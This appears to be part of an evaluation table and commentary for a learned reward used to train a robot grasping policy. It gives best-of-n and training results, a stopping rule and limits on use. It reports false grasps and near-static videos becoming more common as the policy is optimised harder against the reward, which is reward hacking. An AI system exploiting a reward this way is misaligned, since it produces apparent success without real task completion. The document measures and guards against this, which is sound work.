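| Best-of-n | n = 2: success 43%, false grasps 18% (interval 15% to 22%). n = 4: success 52%, false grasps 25% (20% to 30%) |
| Pilot training | Three runs, with new labels after 0, 10, 20 and 40 updates. Success: 32%, 39%, 44%, 42%. False grasps: 13%, 16%, 22%, 33%. Upper limits after training: 19%, 27%, 38% |
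| Permitted use | Choosing between two videos, or training this policy for up to 10 updates, but not both together |
| Not permitted | Best-of-4 or higher, longer training, or monitoring, which nobody has tested |
| Stopping rule | Label 400 new rollouts after five updates. Stop if false grasps reach 20% or near-static videos reach 3%. Stop at 10 updates in any case, then measure the final copy on new starting images |
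| What triggers a new check | A new generator, IDM, camera, task, prompt or reward version; more exploration noise; or an average score above 0.64, the highest level at which the labels met both conditions |

Best-of-4 would complete more tasks than either permitted use, so the decision depends on how serious a false grasp is as well as on the reward. In a simulator that resets itself, the developers could reasonably drop the limit on false grasps and allow best-of-4. Longer training would be harder to justify even there, because by update 40 success had stopped rising while false grasps and near-static videos were still becoming more common.
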